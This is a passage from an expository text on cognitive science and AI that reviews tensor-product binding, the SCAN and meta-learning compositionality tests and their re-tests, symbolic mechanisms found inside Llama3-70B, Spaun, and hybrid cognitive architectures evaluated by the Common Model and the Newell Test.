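The same four units represent both sentences, but with different values. To find the lover, the network multiplies the two numbers in each row by the matching numbers in the code for that role, (1, 0), and adds the results. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Together these give (1, 2), which is the code for John. Using the code for the loved one, (0, 1), gives (3, 1), which is the code for Mary. Representing the verb too would require a third role, and so a third number in each role's code.

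A network can also process these matrices without identifying the people they represent. One fixed set of weights that swaps the two columns turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John" and would do the same for any other couple, so the weights work like a rule with variables. The network is also systematic, because once it has the codes for two people and two roles, it can form every combination of them.

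Retrieval was exact because the codes for the two roles are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding gives zero (1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0). If the code for the loved one were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the matrix for "John loves Mary" would have 2.8 and 2.4 in the top row and 2.6 and 0.8 in the bottom row. Retrieving the lover as before would then give (2.8, 2.6), which is John's code plus 0.6 times Mary's. This result is closer to Mary's code (a distance of 1.6) than to John's (1.9), so a network that output the nearest known person would wrongly give Mary as the lover.

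In this case, multiplying the rows by (1, −0.75) instead of the lover's own code cancels Mary's contribution exactly and gives (1, 2) again. This works only if no role's code is a weighted sum of the others, so two-number codes allow at most two roles. A network with more roles will have some interference unless it uses longer codes.

Longer codes require many units when sentences contain other sentences. To represent "Sue knows that John loves Mary", the network has to bind the whole matrix for "John loves Mary" to a further role, the thing known, which multiplies the number of units again. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of two couples, the network must likewise bind each sentence to a role such as "first" or "second" to keep the couples apart. With two numbers per filler and per role, one level takes 4 units, two levels take 8 and three take 16. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have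 ten, one level takes 1,000 units and five levels take ten million.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters could say that all this proves their point, because a network with roles, fillers and operations that ignore what the fillers are is a symbol system in another form. They could also object that the designer chose tensor products to get systematicity, and that a network without them would still be a network. The second objection is stronger, because tensor products show how a network could be systematic but do not explain why brains should be built that way.

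The first complaint overlooks the interference and the growth in size. An ideal symbol system stores a fifth level of nesting as exactly as the first, while a tensor-product network of fixed size must store some of the structure inexactly. The network therefore predicts that people will confuse who did what when roles are similar or sentences are deeply nested. People do have trouble with nested sentences, though a symbol system with a small working memory would predict that too. Pinker and Prince had already distinguished networks that merely run a symbolic program, networks that do away with symbols, and an intermediate possibility in which networks lead researchers to new kinds of symbols and operations. Tensor products fit the intermediate possibility well.

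Prince and Pinker (1988) warned that if connectionists widened the idea of a network to include devices that can compute anything, it would explain nothing without the rules those devices implemented. Von der Malsburg suggests that current language models may be a synthesis of the symbolic and connectionist approaches, because they combine layered networks with feature lists for words that came from language engineering. Nobody assigns these models codes for "lover" and "loved", so only experiments can establish whether they learn anything similar in training.

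## Tests of combination and rule learning in trained networks

To test whether a network can combine known parts, an experimenter has to keep chosen combinations out of training and then test the network on exactly those, because other new sentences may closely resemble ones it was trained on. Brenden Lake, a psychologist at New York University, and Marco Baroni, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, built the best-known test of this kind.

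### SCAN: learning "jump" without learning "jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a network has to translate into actions. "Jump left" becomes "turn left, jump", and "jump around right" becomes "turn right, jump" repeated four times. The commands use 13 words and the answers use six actions, but words such as "twice" and "after" build longer commands out of shorter ones. Anyone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns "jump" can immediately work out "jump twice".

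Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. They tried 180 designs and kept different commands out of training in each experiment.

| Commands held back for the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Every combination with "turn left", after training on "turn left" by itself | 90.3% |
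| Every combination with "jump", after training on "jump" by itself | 1.2% |

The networks had more training evidence for "turn left" than for "jump", although the last two rows look like the same test. The action of turning left also appeared in the answers to "walk left" and many other training commands, whereas the action of jumping appeared only in the answer to "jump". Success was also inconsistent, as one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got the shorter "jump right and turn left" wrong.

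The networks learned gradually from further examples. With eight combinations of "jump" in training, they scored 38.3 percent on the rest, and with 32 they scored 88.4 percent. A learner that had the rule for "twice" would not have needed any. Lake and Baroni conceded that the pure version of the test may be too harsh, since nothing in the training data indicated that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. The networks did poorly on long commands partly because they ended their output at the wrong point. Giving the best network the correct output length raised its score from 20.8 to 60.2 percent.

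Other researchers soon reported better results. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that well-tuned networks with attention generalize to some degree on SCAN, and proposed a harder version that goes from actions to commands. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new combinations of words the network had already learned well, such as "around" with "right". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that networks of the type used for images did better than recurrent ones, but that their errors followed no rule. A transformer that Lake and Baroni later trained in the ordinary way still got more than 99 percent of the "jump" combinations wrong.

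### Practice at learning new languages

Lake and Baroni had suggested in 2017 that a network might pick up general rules if it had to learn many related tasks rather than one. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried this with a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. It works as follows:

1. A program invents a tiny language. Four of its words each stand for a color, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange the colors of the words around them.
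2. The program writes 14 example phrases with their meanings, and ten further phrases as questions.
3. The network receives one question together with all 14 examples, as a single long input, and answers with a sequence of colors.
4. Back-propagation adjusts the weights toward the right answer. The network also has to answer the 14 example phrases themselves, which it can do by copying.
5. The program moves on to another language, in which the same words mean different things. There are 100,000 languages in all.
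6. For the test, the weights stay fixed, and the network gets a language it has never seen.

Storing the meanings in the weights doesn't help because they keep changing, so the network can reduce its error only by learning to work them out from the examples in its input. A language model does something similar when it picks up a new task from a few examples in a user's request. Lake and Baroni's network was far smaller than a language model, with about 1.4 million weights.

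They compared it with people on one particular language:

| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | each stands for a color | "dax" is red |
| fep | repeats the color before it three times | "dax fep" is red red red |
| blicket | puts the first color on both sides of the second | "wif blicket dax" is green red green |
| kiki | gives the meaning of what follows, then of what comes before | "dax kiki lug" is blue red |

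The functions can be combined. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" applies last, so the answer is blue, then green red green. "Zup" had the same role as "jump" in SCAN, because it appeared only by itself in the examples.

The 25 people in the experiment, who could see the examples throughout, gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time. The best of ten trained networks got every question right when it always gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, 82.4 percent were right. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating a function word as another color.

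This match is weaker evidence than it looks. Lake and Baroni wanted to model people's errors as well as their correct answers, so in training they replaced a fifth of the right answers with typical human mistakes, a proportion they chose to fit people's score of 80.7 percent. A network that learned its training material well was therefore bound to score close to people. They also tested a symbolic model that was given the correct rules and made the same kinds of mistake, and it predicted people's answers as well as the network did. The symbolic model scored −357.2 and the network −358.1, on a measure where scores closer to zero are better and a gap of eight counts as a real difference.

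The network did clearly better than the symbolic model in a second experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of seven phrases without seeing any examples. However, the network had learned from other participants' guesses about the same phrases, while the symbolic model had only three fixed tendencies. This is fair evidence that networks are easier to fit to people's habits, but weaker evidence about whether people's minds work like networks.

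Lake and Baroni also returned to SCAN. For each practice round they shuffled the meanings of words, so that "jump" might mean walk in one round and look in the next. Errors on the "jump" combinations fell from 99.27 percent to 0.22 percent, and errors on "around right" from 51.13 percent to 0.04 percent. The designers had to choose which words to shuffle, so they supplied some knowledge about word classes. The new method failed on all of the longer commands.

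They concluded that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. They acknowledged that the method depends on a new language resembling the practice languages in kind, and they did not expect it to handle forms the network had never practiced.

### The re-tests

Goodale and Mascarenhas, who restated the 1988 argument, also ran a new test of Lake and Baroni's most systematic network on the language people had learned. They generated 100 random phrases and tried each with every assignment of words to colors. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

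One phrase they examined closely has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". If "dax" is red and "zup" is pink, the answer is pink pink pink, then red pink red. The network got this right for 46 percent of the assignments of colors to words. In the same languages, it correctly answered the phrase with "zup" in place of "dax", which has an identical structure. Its score also ranged from 16 percent when "zup" was yellow to 62 percent when it was green, though the color would make no difference to a system that applied the rules.

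Lake suggested in private correspondence that the order of the examples, which Goodale and Mascarenhas had kept constant, might explain the low score. Shuffling the examples raised it from 46 to 64 percent. Some of the remaining errors are defensible, because the phrase can be read with "blicket" applying last. If both readings count as correct, the score rises to 86 percent. That is a decent result for a small network, but Goodale and Mascarenhas reasonably reply that sensitivity to the order of the examples is another failure to be systematic.

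They then changed the meaning of "fep". In the practice languages, every function produced between two and eight colors. The network failed when "fep" meant repeating a color nine times or giving it just once, even when the question was one of the examples in its input and it only had to copy the answer. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network without any rules of length four. It could not reliably handle "repeat four times", although it had practiced three and five. They expect that people would do this easily, which is very plausible, but they did not test any.

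The condition Lake and Baroni stated covers the failures at one and nine repetitions, but not the 25 phrases, because those belong to the language on which Lake and Baroni had called the network perfectly systematic.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni used to check the network's progress had the same combination of function rules as a practice language, with different words and colors. The network scored lowest, at 41 percent, on a language in which one word meant "twice" and another "thrice". The only example with "twice" applied both words to one color and gave that color six times in a row. Someone who knew that "thrice" makes three could infer that "twice" makes two, but the network treated "twice" as another "thrice".

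Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues published the most thorough re-test, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, in November 2026. They retrained the network, which scored 95.2 percent on Lake and Baroni's 200 languages. They then varied one thing at a time and separated the failures that Lake and Baroni had predicted from those they had not.

The network did much worse on rules of an unfamiliar form. It scored 95 percent on new pairings of rule parts that it had practiced separately, but between 13 and 45 percent when a function word stood in an unfamiliar position, took three arguments or ignored one of its two, though the examples showed these rules just as often. In another test, "dax" stood for two colors, blue and yellow, which no color word had done during training. The network reproduced all the examples that implied this meaning,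 but gave only one color when the question was "dax" alone.

Lake and Baroni's condition does not account for the second group. Accuracy fell from 98.4 percent on two-word questions to 64.5 percent on eight-word questions, even though the practice questions covered all those lengths. The clearest case involved two functions, one that reverses the order of its arguments and one that preserves it. Both were of a familiar kind, the examples showed them together, and the network could reproduce every example. Willkomm and colleagues asked the network to apply three functions in a row, first reversing, then preserving, then reversing again. They also tested the inner part of the question by itself, and the outer part with the correct inner answer filled in. The network got both parts right in 98.8 percent of cases but never got the whole question right. It mostly answered as if all three functions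 were the reversing one. When the two functions were swapped, it got both parts right every time and the whole question right in 2.6 percent of cases.

This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn feared, a system that can handle the parts of a thought but can't combine them. A symbol system that could do the inner and outer steps could also do the whole problem, because the problem consists only of those steps. But the network had to produce its answer with nowhere to write the inner result. It got the outer step right once the inner answer was written out, so a version that wrote down the inner answer and read it back, as language models do, would presumably succeed. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that such models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems require long chains of dependent steps.

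Willkomm and colleagues suggest that the size and variety of large models' training text may hide an analogous weakness. Their own experiments cannot establish that, since they used small networks whose practice questions and answers never exceeded eight words or colors. Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on their own task in 2023, and it scored 58 percent. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so the score does not describe its current models. Willkomm and colleagues do not claim that people would pass their tests. Nobody has measured how people do on the three-function questions, and some would surely get them wrong.

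### Symbols for the problem, networks for the process

Lake has also helped propose a way to settle the wider dispute. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses Marr's levels of description to argue that symbol systems belong at the computational level, where they describe the problems a mind has to solve. Language, logic and mathematics have symbolic structure, so anyone who deals with them successfully will behave roughly as a symbol system would. On this account, networks belong one level down, at the level of representation and algorithm, and describe how people come close to the symbolic answer without reaching it exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed networks only the lowest level, the physical machinery.

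The case rests on three abilities that people used to cite as signs of symbols in the mind:

- **Combining known parts.** Language models can write a poem in Shakespeare's style that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination they are unlikely to have met in training. Griffiths and colleagues also cite Lake and Baroni's 2023 network here.
- **Producing new structures.** In a study of GPT-2, an early language model, about 67 percent of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared.
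- **Learning quickly from little.** Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner needs some prior tendency to prefer certain rules. Networks that have practiced on many tasks acquire such tendencies, and can then learn simple formal languages from a few examples.

Griffiths and colleagues concede much of the third point. By the estimates they cite, people learn their language from 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions of words or pieces of words. Models trained on only as much text as a person learns from are much less impressive. The researchers also concede that a misspelling or a change of tone can alter how a model responds to a dangerous request. They do not claim that networks match people in coherence or truthfulness.

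Griffiths and colleagues mainly argue that if a system without symbols can do something, then the fact that people do it too does not prove that people have symbols. This is a good argument, but it works only if the network has no symbols inside. Training might have built them, and in that case the behavior would still come from symbol processing. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this, and list the inner workings of networks as one of four subjects for research. The others are better tests for comparing people with machines, networks that learn from the kind of experience a child has, and models that predict human behavior in detail.

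They also leave open the large question of whether a network could get these abilities from a child's experience, and nobody knows the answer. The networks that show them all learned from text, computer code or mathematics, which are products of symbolic systems, while a child hears language but reads no code. Later re-tests have weakened their evidence from the 2023 network, though their evidence from language models doesn't depend on it.

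### Looking for variables inside a language model

Taylor Webb, one of the five, had already studied the inner workings of a language model. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined Llama3-70B, a model with about 70 billion weights that anyone can download and inspect. They gave it two complete groups of three words and the first two words of a third. The groups followed one of two patterns, ABA ("lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"). After two ABA groups, the correct completion of "fish paper" is "fish". Psychologists have used the same patterns to test whether infants learn rules. Yang and colleagues chose the words at random so that the model could not rely on which words usually go together, and it was right 95 percent of the time.

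The attention mechanism in each layer of a language model consists of many heads, small components with their own weights. Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of head solve the task in sequence:

1. In the early layers, **symbol abstraction heads** compare the words within a group. When the third word is the same as the first, they mark it as an A, whatever the word is.
2. In the middle layers, **symbolic induction heads** look at the marks in the complete groups and predict which mark comes next.
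3. In the late layers, **retrieval heads** find the word that has that mark in the unfinished group, and the model produces it.

These steps are very close to what a production rule does when it binds a word to a variable, acts on the variable and puts the word back.

To test the proposal, the researchers copied the output of single heads from one run of the model into another. In a simplified version with one complete group, the first run has "lamp river lamp, fish paper", which follows ABA, and the second has "river lamp lamp, paper fish", which follows ABB. In both runs, the complete group ends with "lamp" and the right answer is "fish". If a head carries only information about particular words, copying its output from the second run into the first should leave the answer as "fish". If it carries the abstract pattern, the first run should now follow ABB and move toward "paper", which was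 the answer to neither run. A fairly small number of heads in the early and middle layers had this effect, at the positions the proposal predicted. In a similar comparison that kept the pattern and exchanged the last two words, heads in the late layers carried the actual word.

Yang and colleagues also switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off other heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all of them to get the same result.

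This is much better evidence than a test score, because the experimenters changed something inside the model and predicted its new answer. But it covers one simple task, and the copying and switching-off experiments used only 20 prompts each. The marks were also not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head kept some trace of the particular words, which a symbol in Newell and Simon's sense would not. Yang and colleagues think this trace could explain why subject matter affects how well language models reason, as it does with people.

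### When networks develop variables

It was still unclear why networks develop such heads. The transformer's design might favor them, or the training data might. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, varying both the design and the data. They calculated the average difference between a network's internal numbers for the two patterns and added it at the word that completes the example group. The flip rate is the share of trials in which the network then answered by the other pattern. A high rate means that the network represents the pattern separately from the words.

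The data mattered most:

| What varied in training | Low variety | High variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: flip rate near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Number of words | 50: 0% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Words that only ever played one role | All of them: near 0% | None of them: 98% |

With 100 words and two patterns, the network answered new questions correctly even though its flip rate was 5 percent. It had found a solution based on simple statistics, and it learned the abstract one only after much longer training. Correct behavior is therefore a poor guide to how a network works internally, as Goodale and Mascarenhas had insisted.

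The network's design made little difference. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables, and the flip rate stayed at 90 percent or above. A plain layered network with no attention reached 100 percent in all five runs. They found similar results in a second task, in which the network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". There the networks seemed to add a common tag to each name and its attribute, and to look up the answer by the tag. This way of binding variables is simpler than Smolensky's tensor products, and the networks learned it in training.

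This is some evidence that learning from varied experience could explain systematicity without a built-in symbol system. However, Li and Webb's training data were artificial, and their flip rate detects only whether a network separately represents which of two patterns applies, a single yes-or-no fact. A network can do this without having symbols that it can combine freely.

Their result also fits the re-tests better than it first seems. Lake and Baroni's network did well when familiar rules came with new words and colors, which is the kind of variety Li and Webb mostly supplied. It failed when the rules themselves took a new form or had to be combined in a new way. The small networks in these experiments apparently learn to abstract from the words well before they learn to abstract from the rules. Li and Webb's networks also developed only the first of the three kinds of head in Llama3-70B,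 and applied the pattern by another method. They suspect that more varied rules would produce the other two kinds, but have not yet tested this.

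## Brain-like and consensus architectures, and how architectures score on Newell's criteria

Li and Webb relied on training to produce something like variables, but Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, built them in. His group's model, Spaun, is a network of simulated nerve cells that takes in pictures of digits, remembers them, reasons about them and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith's *Spaun* describes a version with 2.3 million cells that performs six tasks, and the group's 2012 paper in *Science* describes one with 2.5 million cells that performs eight. A human brain has about 34,000 times as many cells as the larger version.

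### Binding with spikes

Units in most artificial networks pass on a number. Nerve cells mostly send spikes, which are brief, nearly identical pulses, and so do the simulated cells in Spaun. Each simulated cell adds up its incoming current, some of which leaks away, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and starts again. Groups of cells represent numbers through their firing rates. If one cell fires faster as a number rises and another fires faster as it falls, the difference between their rates roughly gives the number. With enough cells, each tuned to a different pattern, a group can represent a long list of numbers. Eliasmith's team calculates the connection weights that make one group of cells represent, for example, the sum of the lists represented by two others.

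Spaun also needs a way to bind an item to a role. Smolensky's tensor products do this by multiplication, but the result is longer than the lists of numbers that go into it. Spaun does the same multiplications but then adds the products in groups, so the result is only as long as each original list. This operation is called circular convolution, and Tony Plate had proposed it for binding in the 1990s.

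A toy example with three numbers per item shows how the compression makes recall inexact. Let "four" be (2, 0, 1) and "three" be (1, 3, 0). The code for the first position in a list is (0, 1, 0), and convolution with it moves an item's numbers one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. The code for the second position is (0, 0, 1), which moves them two places. To store "four, three", the network adds (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1) and keeps only the sum, (4, 2, 1). To recall the first digit, it moves the sum back one place and gets (2, 1, 4), which is "four" plus a shifted copy of "three", (0, 1, 3). It then compares this result with every known digit and picks the nearest. "Four" is 3.2 away and "three" is 4.6 away, so it correctly picks "four".

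Spaun's lists have 512 numbers and its position codes are less tidy, so the remnants look like random noise. Five levels of nesting would still take 512 numbers, compared with ten million units for tensor products in the earlier example. But each extra item or level adds noise, and eventually the last step picks the wrong item. The limit on memory therefore follows from the coding rather than from a separate assumption.

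### From a seen digit to a drawn one

Eliasmith, Bekolay and colleagues (2015), in *Spaun*, list nine groups of neurons, which the model combines differently for each task. In the list-memory task, Spaun might receive pictures of the letter A and the digit 3, which select the task, then the handwritten digits 4, 3, 2 and 6 in brackets, then a question mark. The run goes roughly like this:

1. **Seeing.** Each picture has 784 pixels. Layers of cells that the designers trained beforehand on handwritten digits compress it to 50 numbers.
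2. **Encoding.** Another group turns the 50 numbers into the code for a digit and binds it to its position in the list.
3. **Remembering.** The bound pair joins the sum in working memory, where the cells excite one another and so keep the pattern going after the picture has gone.
4. **Choosing an action.** A model of the basal ganglia, where ACT-R also places the choice of rules, constantly compares the current state with the conditions for each action. When the question mark appears, answering wins, and this opens the path from memory to the next group.
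5. **Decoding.** That group unbinds the first position and cleans up the result, as in the toy example.
6. **Drawing.** The motor groups expand the code for "four" into a path for the hand and then into commands to the arm, which draws a 4. Decoding then moves on to the second position.

The fourth step works like a production rule, but its condition is a degree of similarity rather than an exact match. In related simulations by the same group, choosing a simple action took about 40 milliseconds, close to ACT-R's 50. The simulated time depends on how long the chemical signals between cells last, whereas ACT-R's designers chose the 50-millisecond figure.

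The other tasks include copying a digit's style of handwriting, counting up from a number, answering questions about a list, learning which of three choices brings the most reward, and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. Spaun recognized 94 percent of new handwritten digits, compared with about 98 percent for people. Like people, it recalled the beginning and end of a list best. It took about 419 milliseconds per count, while people counting silently take about 344, with a standard deviation of 135. Its adjusted score on the pattern problems was 88 percent, about the same as the 89 percent that college students scored on comparable problems.

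Some of these matches are better evidence than others. The recall curve is good evidence because it arose from noise in the memory. The counting time is within the human range, but that range is so wide that many models would fit it. Spaun's designers also did most of what a learner would have to do, since they chose the tasks, the codes and nearly all the weights. Only the reward task changes any connections while the model runs. Later versions could follow some simple instructions. Spaun shows that realistic simulated neurons can run processes with roles and fillers, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had never denied. It goes beyond their argument by showing that the neurons affect the result, since a perfect symbol system would remember the middle of a list as well as its ends.

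### Three other ways to join symbols and numbers

**Leabra**, developed by Randall O'Reilly and Yuko Munakata, is a neural network with no separate symbolic part. Its connections run in both directions, and its units inhibit one another so that only a few stay active. It learns partly by Hebb's rule and partly from the difference between the network's predictions and what then happens. Symbol-like behavior is supposed to come from units modeled on the prefrontal cortex, which hold a pattern steady until a model of the basal ganglia lets a new one in. Francisco Calvo Garzón and Eliana Colunga used this kind of learning on the ABA and ABB patterns that psychologists had played to infants. After training on syllables that were sometimes consistently doubled, their network needed only brief exposure to tell the two patterns apart. As with Lake and Baroni's network, the abstraction depended on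 the experimenters choosing suitable practice.

**CLARION**, by the computer scientist Ron Sun, uses both rules, which hold knowledge a person can state, and neural networks, which hold skills a person cannot put into words. Both recommend actions, and the system combines their recommendations. When an action chosen by the networks works, CLARION can write a rule for it, then broaden or narrow the rule according to later results. It can therefore learn a rule from practice, whereas Soar has to derive one by reasoning. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, notes that CLARION also has low-level drives that influence behavior, but does not support traditional search through problem spaces.

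**Sigma**, which Rosenbloom began after his work on Soar, combines symbolic and numerical processing in a layer beneath the architecture. Its basic element is a factor graph, which breaks one large function of many variables into small ones that exchange messages. The rule "If it is a bird, it flies" can be a small table with a 1 where a bird flies and a 0 where it does not. Changing the entries to 0.95 and 0.05 turns the rule into a probability, and the same message passing handles both. Symbols in Sigma are thus a special case of numbers. Rosenbloom aims for what he calls functional elegance, which means getting many abilities from few mechanisms. Newell also favored this approach, while Minsky favored the opposite.

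### What the builders agreed on

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, who had worked on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, published what they thought their field had come to agree on. They called it a standard model of the mind, after the standard model in physics, and researchers now call it the Common Model of Cognition. It has five parts: perception, movement, a declarative memory for facts, a procedural memory for skills, and a working memory that connects the other four. Procedural memory selects one action per cycle of about 50 milliseconds, though much goes on in parallel within each cycle. Complex behavior comes from a sequence of cycles, and there is no special module for planning or language. The memories hold symbolic structures with numbers attached, such as a measure of how recently the system used a fact. Everything in long-term memory can be learned, and learning happens in small steps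 as a by-product of acting.

The three listed emotion, mental imagery, social cognition and the ability to think about one's own thinking among the things they had left out. They did not say whether memory for events is separate from memory for facts, a point on which Soar and ACT-R differ. The three systems are also not fully independent, since Rosenbloom worked on two of them and Soar took its rules for recall from ACT-R. Their agreement therefore shows what one research tradition assumes, but is only indirect evidence that those assumptions are true.

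In 2021, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model against brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks, which included gambling, listening to stories, judging social situations and holding pictures in memory. They matched each part of the model to a brain region and used its connections to predict which regions drive which others. They then fitted these predicted connections and six alternatives from neuroscience to the scans. In three of the alternatives, signals pass along a hierarchy of regions, and in the other three, a single hub exchanges signals with all the other regions. A statistical comparison that penalizes needless complexity favored the Common Model by a wide margin, in every task and overall. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, points out that the comparison worked without a program or any knowledge of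 the tasks.

The result is impressive for a diagram that came mostly from computer models of behavior. But the regions came from the Common Model itself, and the test covered only the routes between them. A network like Leabra with the same wiring would have led to the same prediction, so the scans can't show whether the memories contain symbols. Ganeriwala and colleagues describe the model as validated by large-scale neuroscience data, but the data support its wiring at most.

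### The Newell Test

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere proposed the Newell Test, which judges theories by twelve criteria taken almost unchanged from a list Newell published in 1980. The one important change was to Newell's requirement that a theory use symbols, which they thought confused a mechanism with an ability. They asked instead whether a theory can bring different pieces of knowledge together, as people do in inference and analogy. Under Newell's requirement, a network without symbols would have failed by definition.

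They applied the test to ACT-R and to what they called classical connectionism, meaning networks of simple units in layers or loops that learn by rules such as back-propagation. Because ACT-R was their own theory, they could hardly claim to judge fairly between the two, so they ranked each theory's results only against its own results on the other criteria. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst".

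| Criterion | What they asked | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | Can it compute anything, with human lapses? | Mixed | Better |
| Real time | Can it respond as fast as people? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behavior | Would its behavior be useful in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does it cope as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
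| Dynamic behavior | Can it handle a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Combining knowledge | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Could it take a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what awareness is useful for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it cover the kinds of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it explain how abilities change in childhood? | Better | Worse |
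| Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and other species? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts correspond to parts of the brain? | Best | Worse |

ACT-R did best on real time because each of its steps has a set duration. Connectionists often converted a unit's activation into a response time with an ad hoc formula, and their networks needed far more practice than people do. Connectionism scored low on vast knowledge mainly because of catastrophic interference, in which learning new material overwrites the old. ACT-R scored only "mixed" on that criterion, since most of its models contained very little knowledge.

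Connectionist models would score very differently now. Anderson and Lebiere suggested reading tests as a measure of language and remarked that no connectionist model was close to taking a college entrance exam. Language models now do very well on such exams. They also hold more knowledge than any other system and combine it freely. Networks have thus improved most on two of the criteria where they ranked low. The old complaints about the real-time criterion still apply, since language models learn from vastly more words than a child hears and their designers do not try to match human response times.

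### Straw men and self-assessment

The journal printed the proposal with more than twenty replies, many from people with theories of their own. Several said that Anderson and Lebiere had compared ACT-R with a weak form of connectionism. Stephen Grossberg, who had been building neural models of the mind since the 1960s, called it "Carnegie Mellon connectionism" and said that his own networks learned quickly without overwriting what they knew. Sun argued that separate networks, with symbolic methods to divide the work among them, also avoid this interference, so hybrid systems deserved higher grades. Calvo Garzón wanted the comparison to include networks like Leabra. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that classical connectionism was too restrictive to meet all the criteria, and said that ACT-R could be seen as a higher-level description of a less restricted kind of network. But they defended their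 definition of classical connectionism as covering the core of the field, and took back only the claim that it covered most existing models.

Anderson and Lebiere acknowledged that the grades were also a matter of opinion, especially for development and evolution, where they could find no good measure. The philosopher Joseph Agassi thought nobody understood language or learning well enough to judge whether a theory had captured them. Sylvain Sirois, a developmental psychologist, thought even the rewritten criterion about combining knowledge favored symbolic theories. Paul Verschure graded his own robot-control architecture and gave it three "bests", though the scheme allows only one.

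Forced rankings cannot show which theory is better, because even a theory that is poor at everything gets a "best" and even one that is good at everything gets a "worst". Wayne Gray and two colleagues, who used ACT-R to study how people work with machines, overlooked this when they added up the grades on six criteria and took ACT-R's better total as support for their choice. The table supports only comparisons within a column, and it should be used to show a theory's builders where to work next.

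Niels Taatgen, an ACT-R researcher, raised a deeper problem, that the test rewards a theory for covering more but not for ruling anything out. A system that could imitate any behavior would do well on most of the criteria and explain nothing. Richard Young suggested asking whether tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the architecture. If a modeler has to struggle to get human behavior out of an architecture, the modeler deserves the credit for a good fit. Young's test would be a better measure of flexibility than the ability to compute anything, and it deals with much of Schultheis's complaint about ACT-R, but nobody had an exact way to measure how much a modeler has to struggle.

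The most concrete exchange was again about the past tense, which Taatgen and Anderson had modeled in ACT-R. At first, their model tries to recall a verb's past tense, or else finds another verb in memory and copies its pattern. With use, ACT-R merges the copying steps into a general "-ed" rule, which begins to override weakly remembered irregular forms and produces errors like "gived". As repetition strengthens the memory of irregular forms, recall takes over and the errors slowly disappear. The model learns without having its mistakes corrected. It also receives verbs at realistic frequencies, so it does not need the sudden increase in regular verbs that Pinker and Prince had criticized in Rumelhart and McClelland's network.

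McClelland and three colleagues replied that the model misses a pattern in the irregular verbs. By their count, 59 percent of them have past tenses ending in the sound "d" or "t", as "kept" does. In a network, the connections that add the "t" to "like" also help to add it to "keep". In the ACT-R model, either the rule or a stored form supplies the whole answer, so the model would treat irregular verbs the same way if their past tenses were completely arbitrary. They said that firing several rules together would fix this and make ACT-R still more like a network. The objection is strong, and the model's main success is weaker than it looks. The model explains that irregular verbs tend to be common because only common ones are heard often enough to be remembered, but as the computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli noted, any learner needs more examples to learn an exception.

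### Taking stock of the movement

The largest survey of the field, by Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos (2020), put the number of cognitive architectures in the hundreds. It examined 84 of them, 49 still under active development, and collected more than 900 practical projects. Hybrid systems were the most common type. By that measure, builders of architectures had settled the old dispute in favor of using both symbols and numbers, but they did not agree on how to combine them.

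Langley, who built the ICARUS architecture, also counted the move to hybrids as progress, along with rule learning, bodies for simulated agents, and separate memories for facts and events. He was more worried about what the field had ignored. In one of his examples, a man who wants a raise tells his boss he knows where she was when she told her husband she was working late. Readers see the blackmail at once, but an ordinary production system has trouble because a rule fires only when all its conditions match, and the story leaves most of them unstated. Langley also found little work on emotion, personality, creativity or the formation of new concepts.

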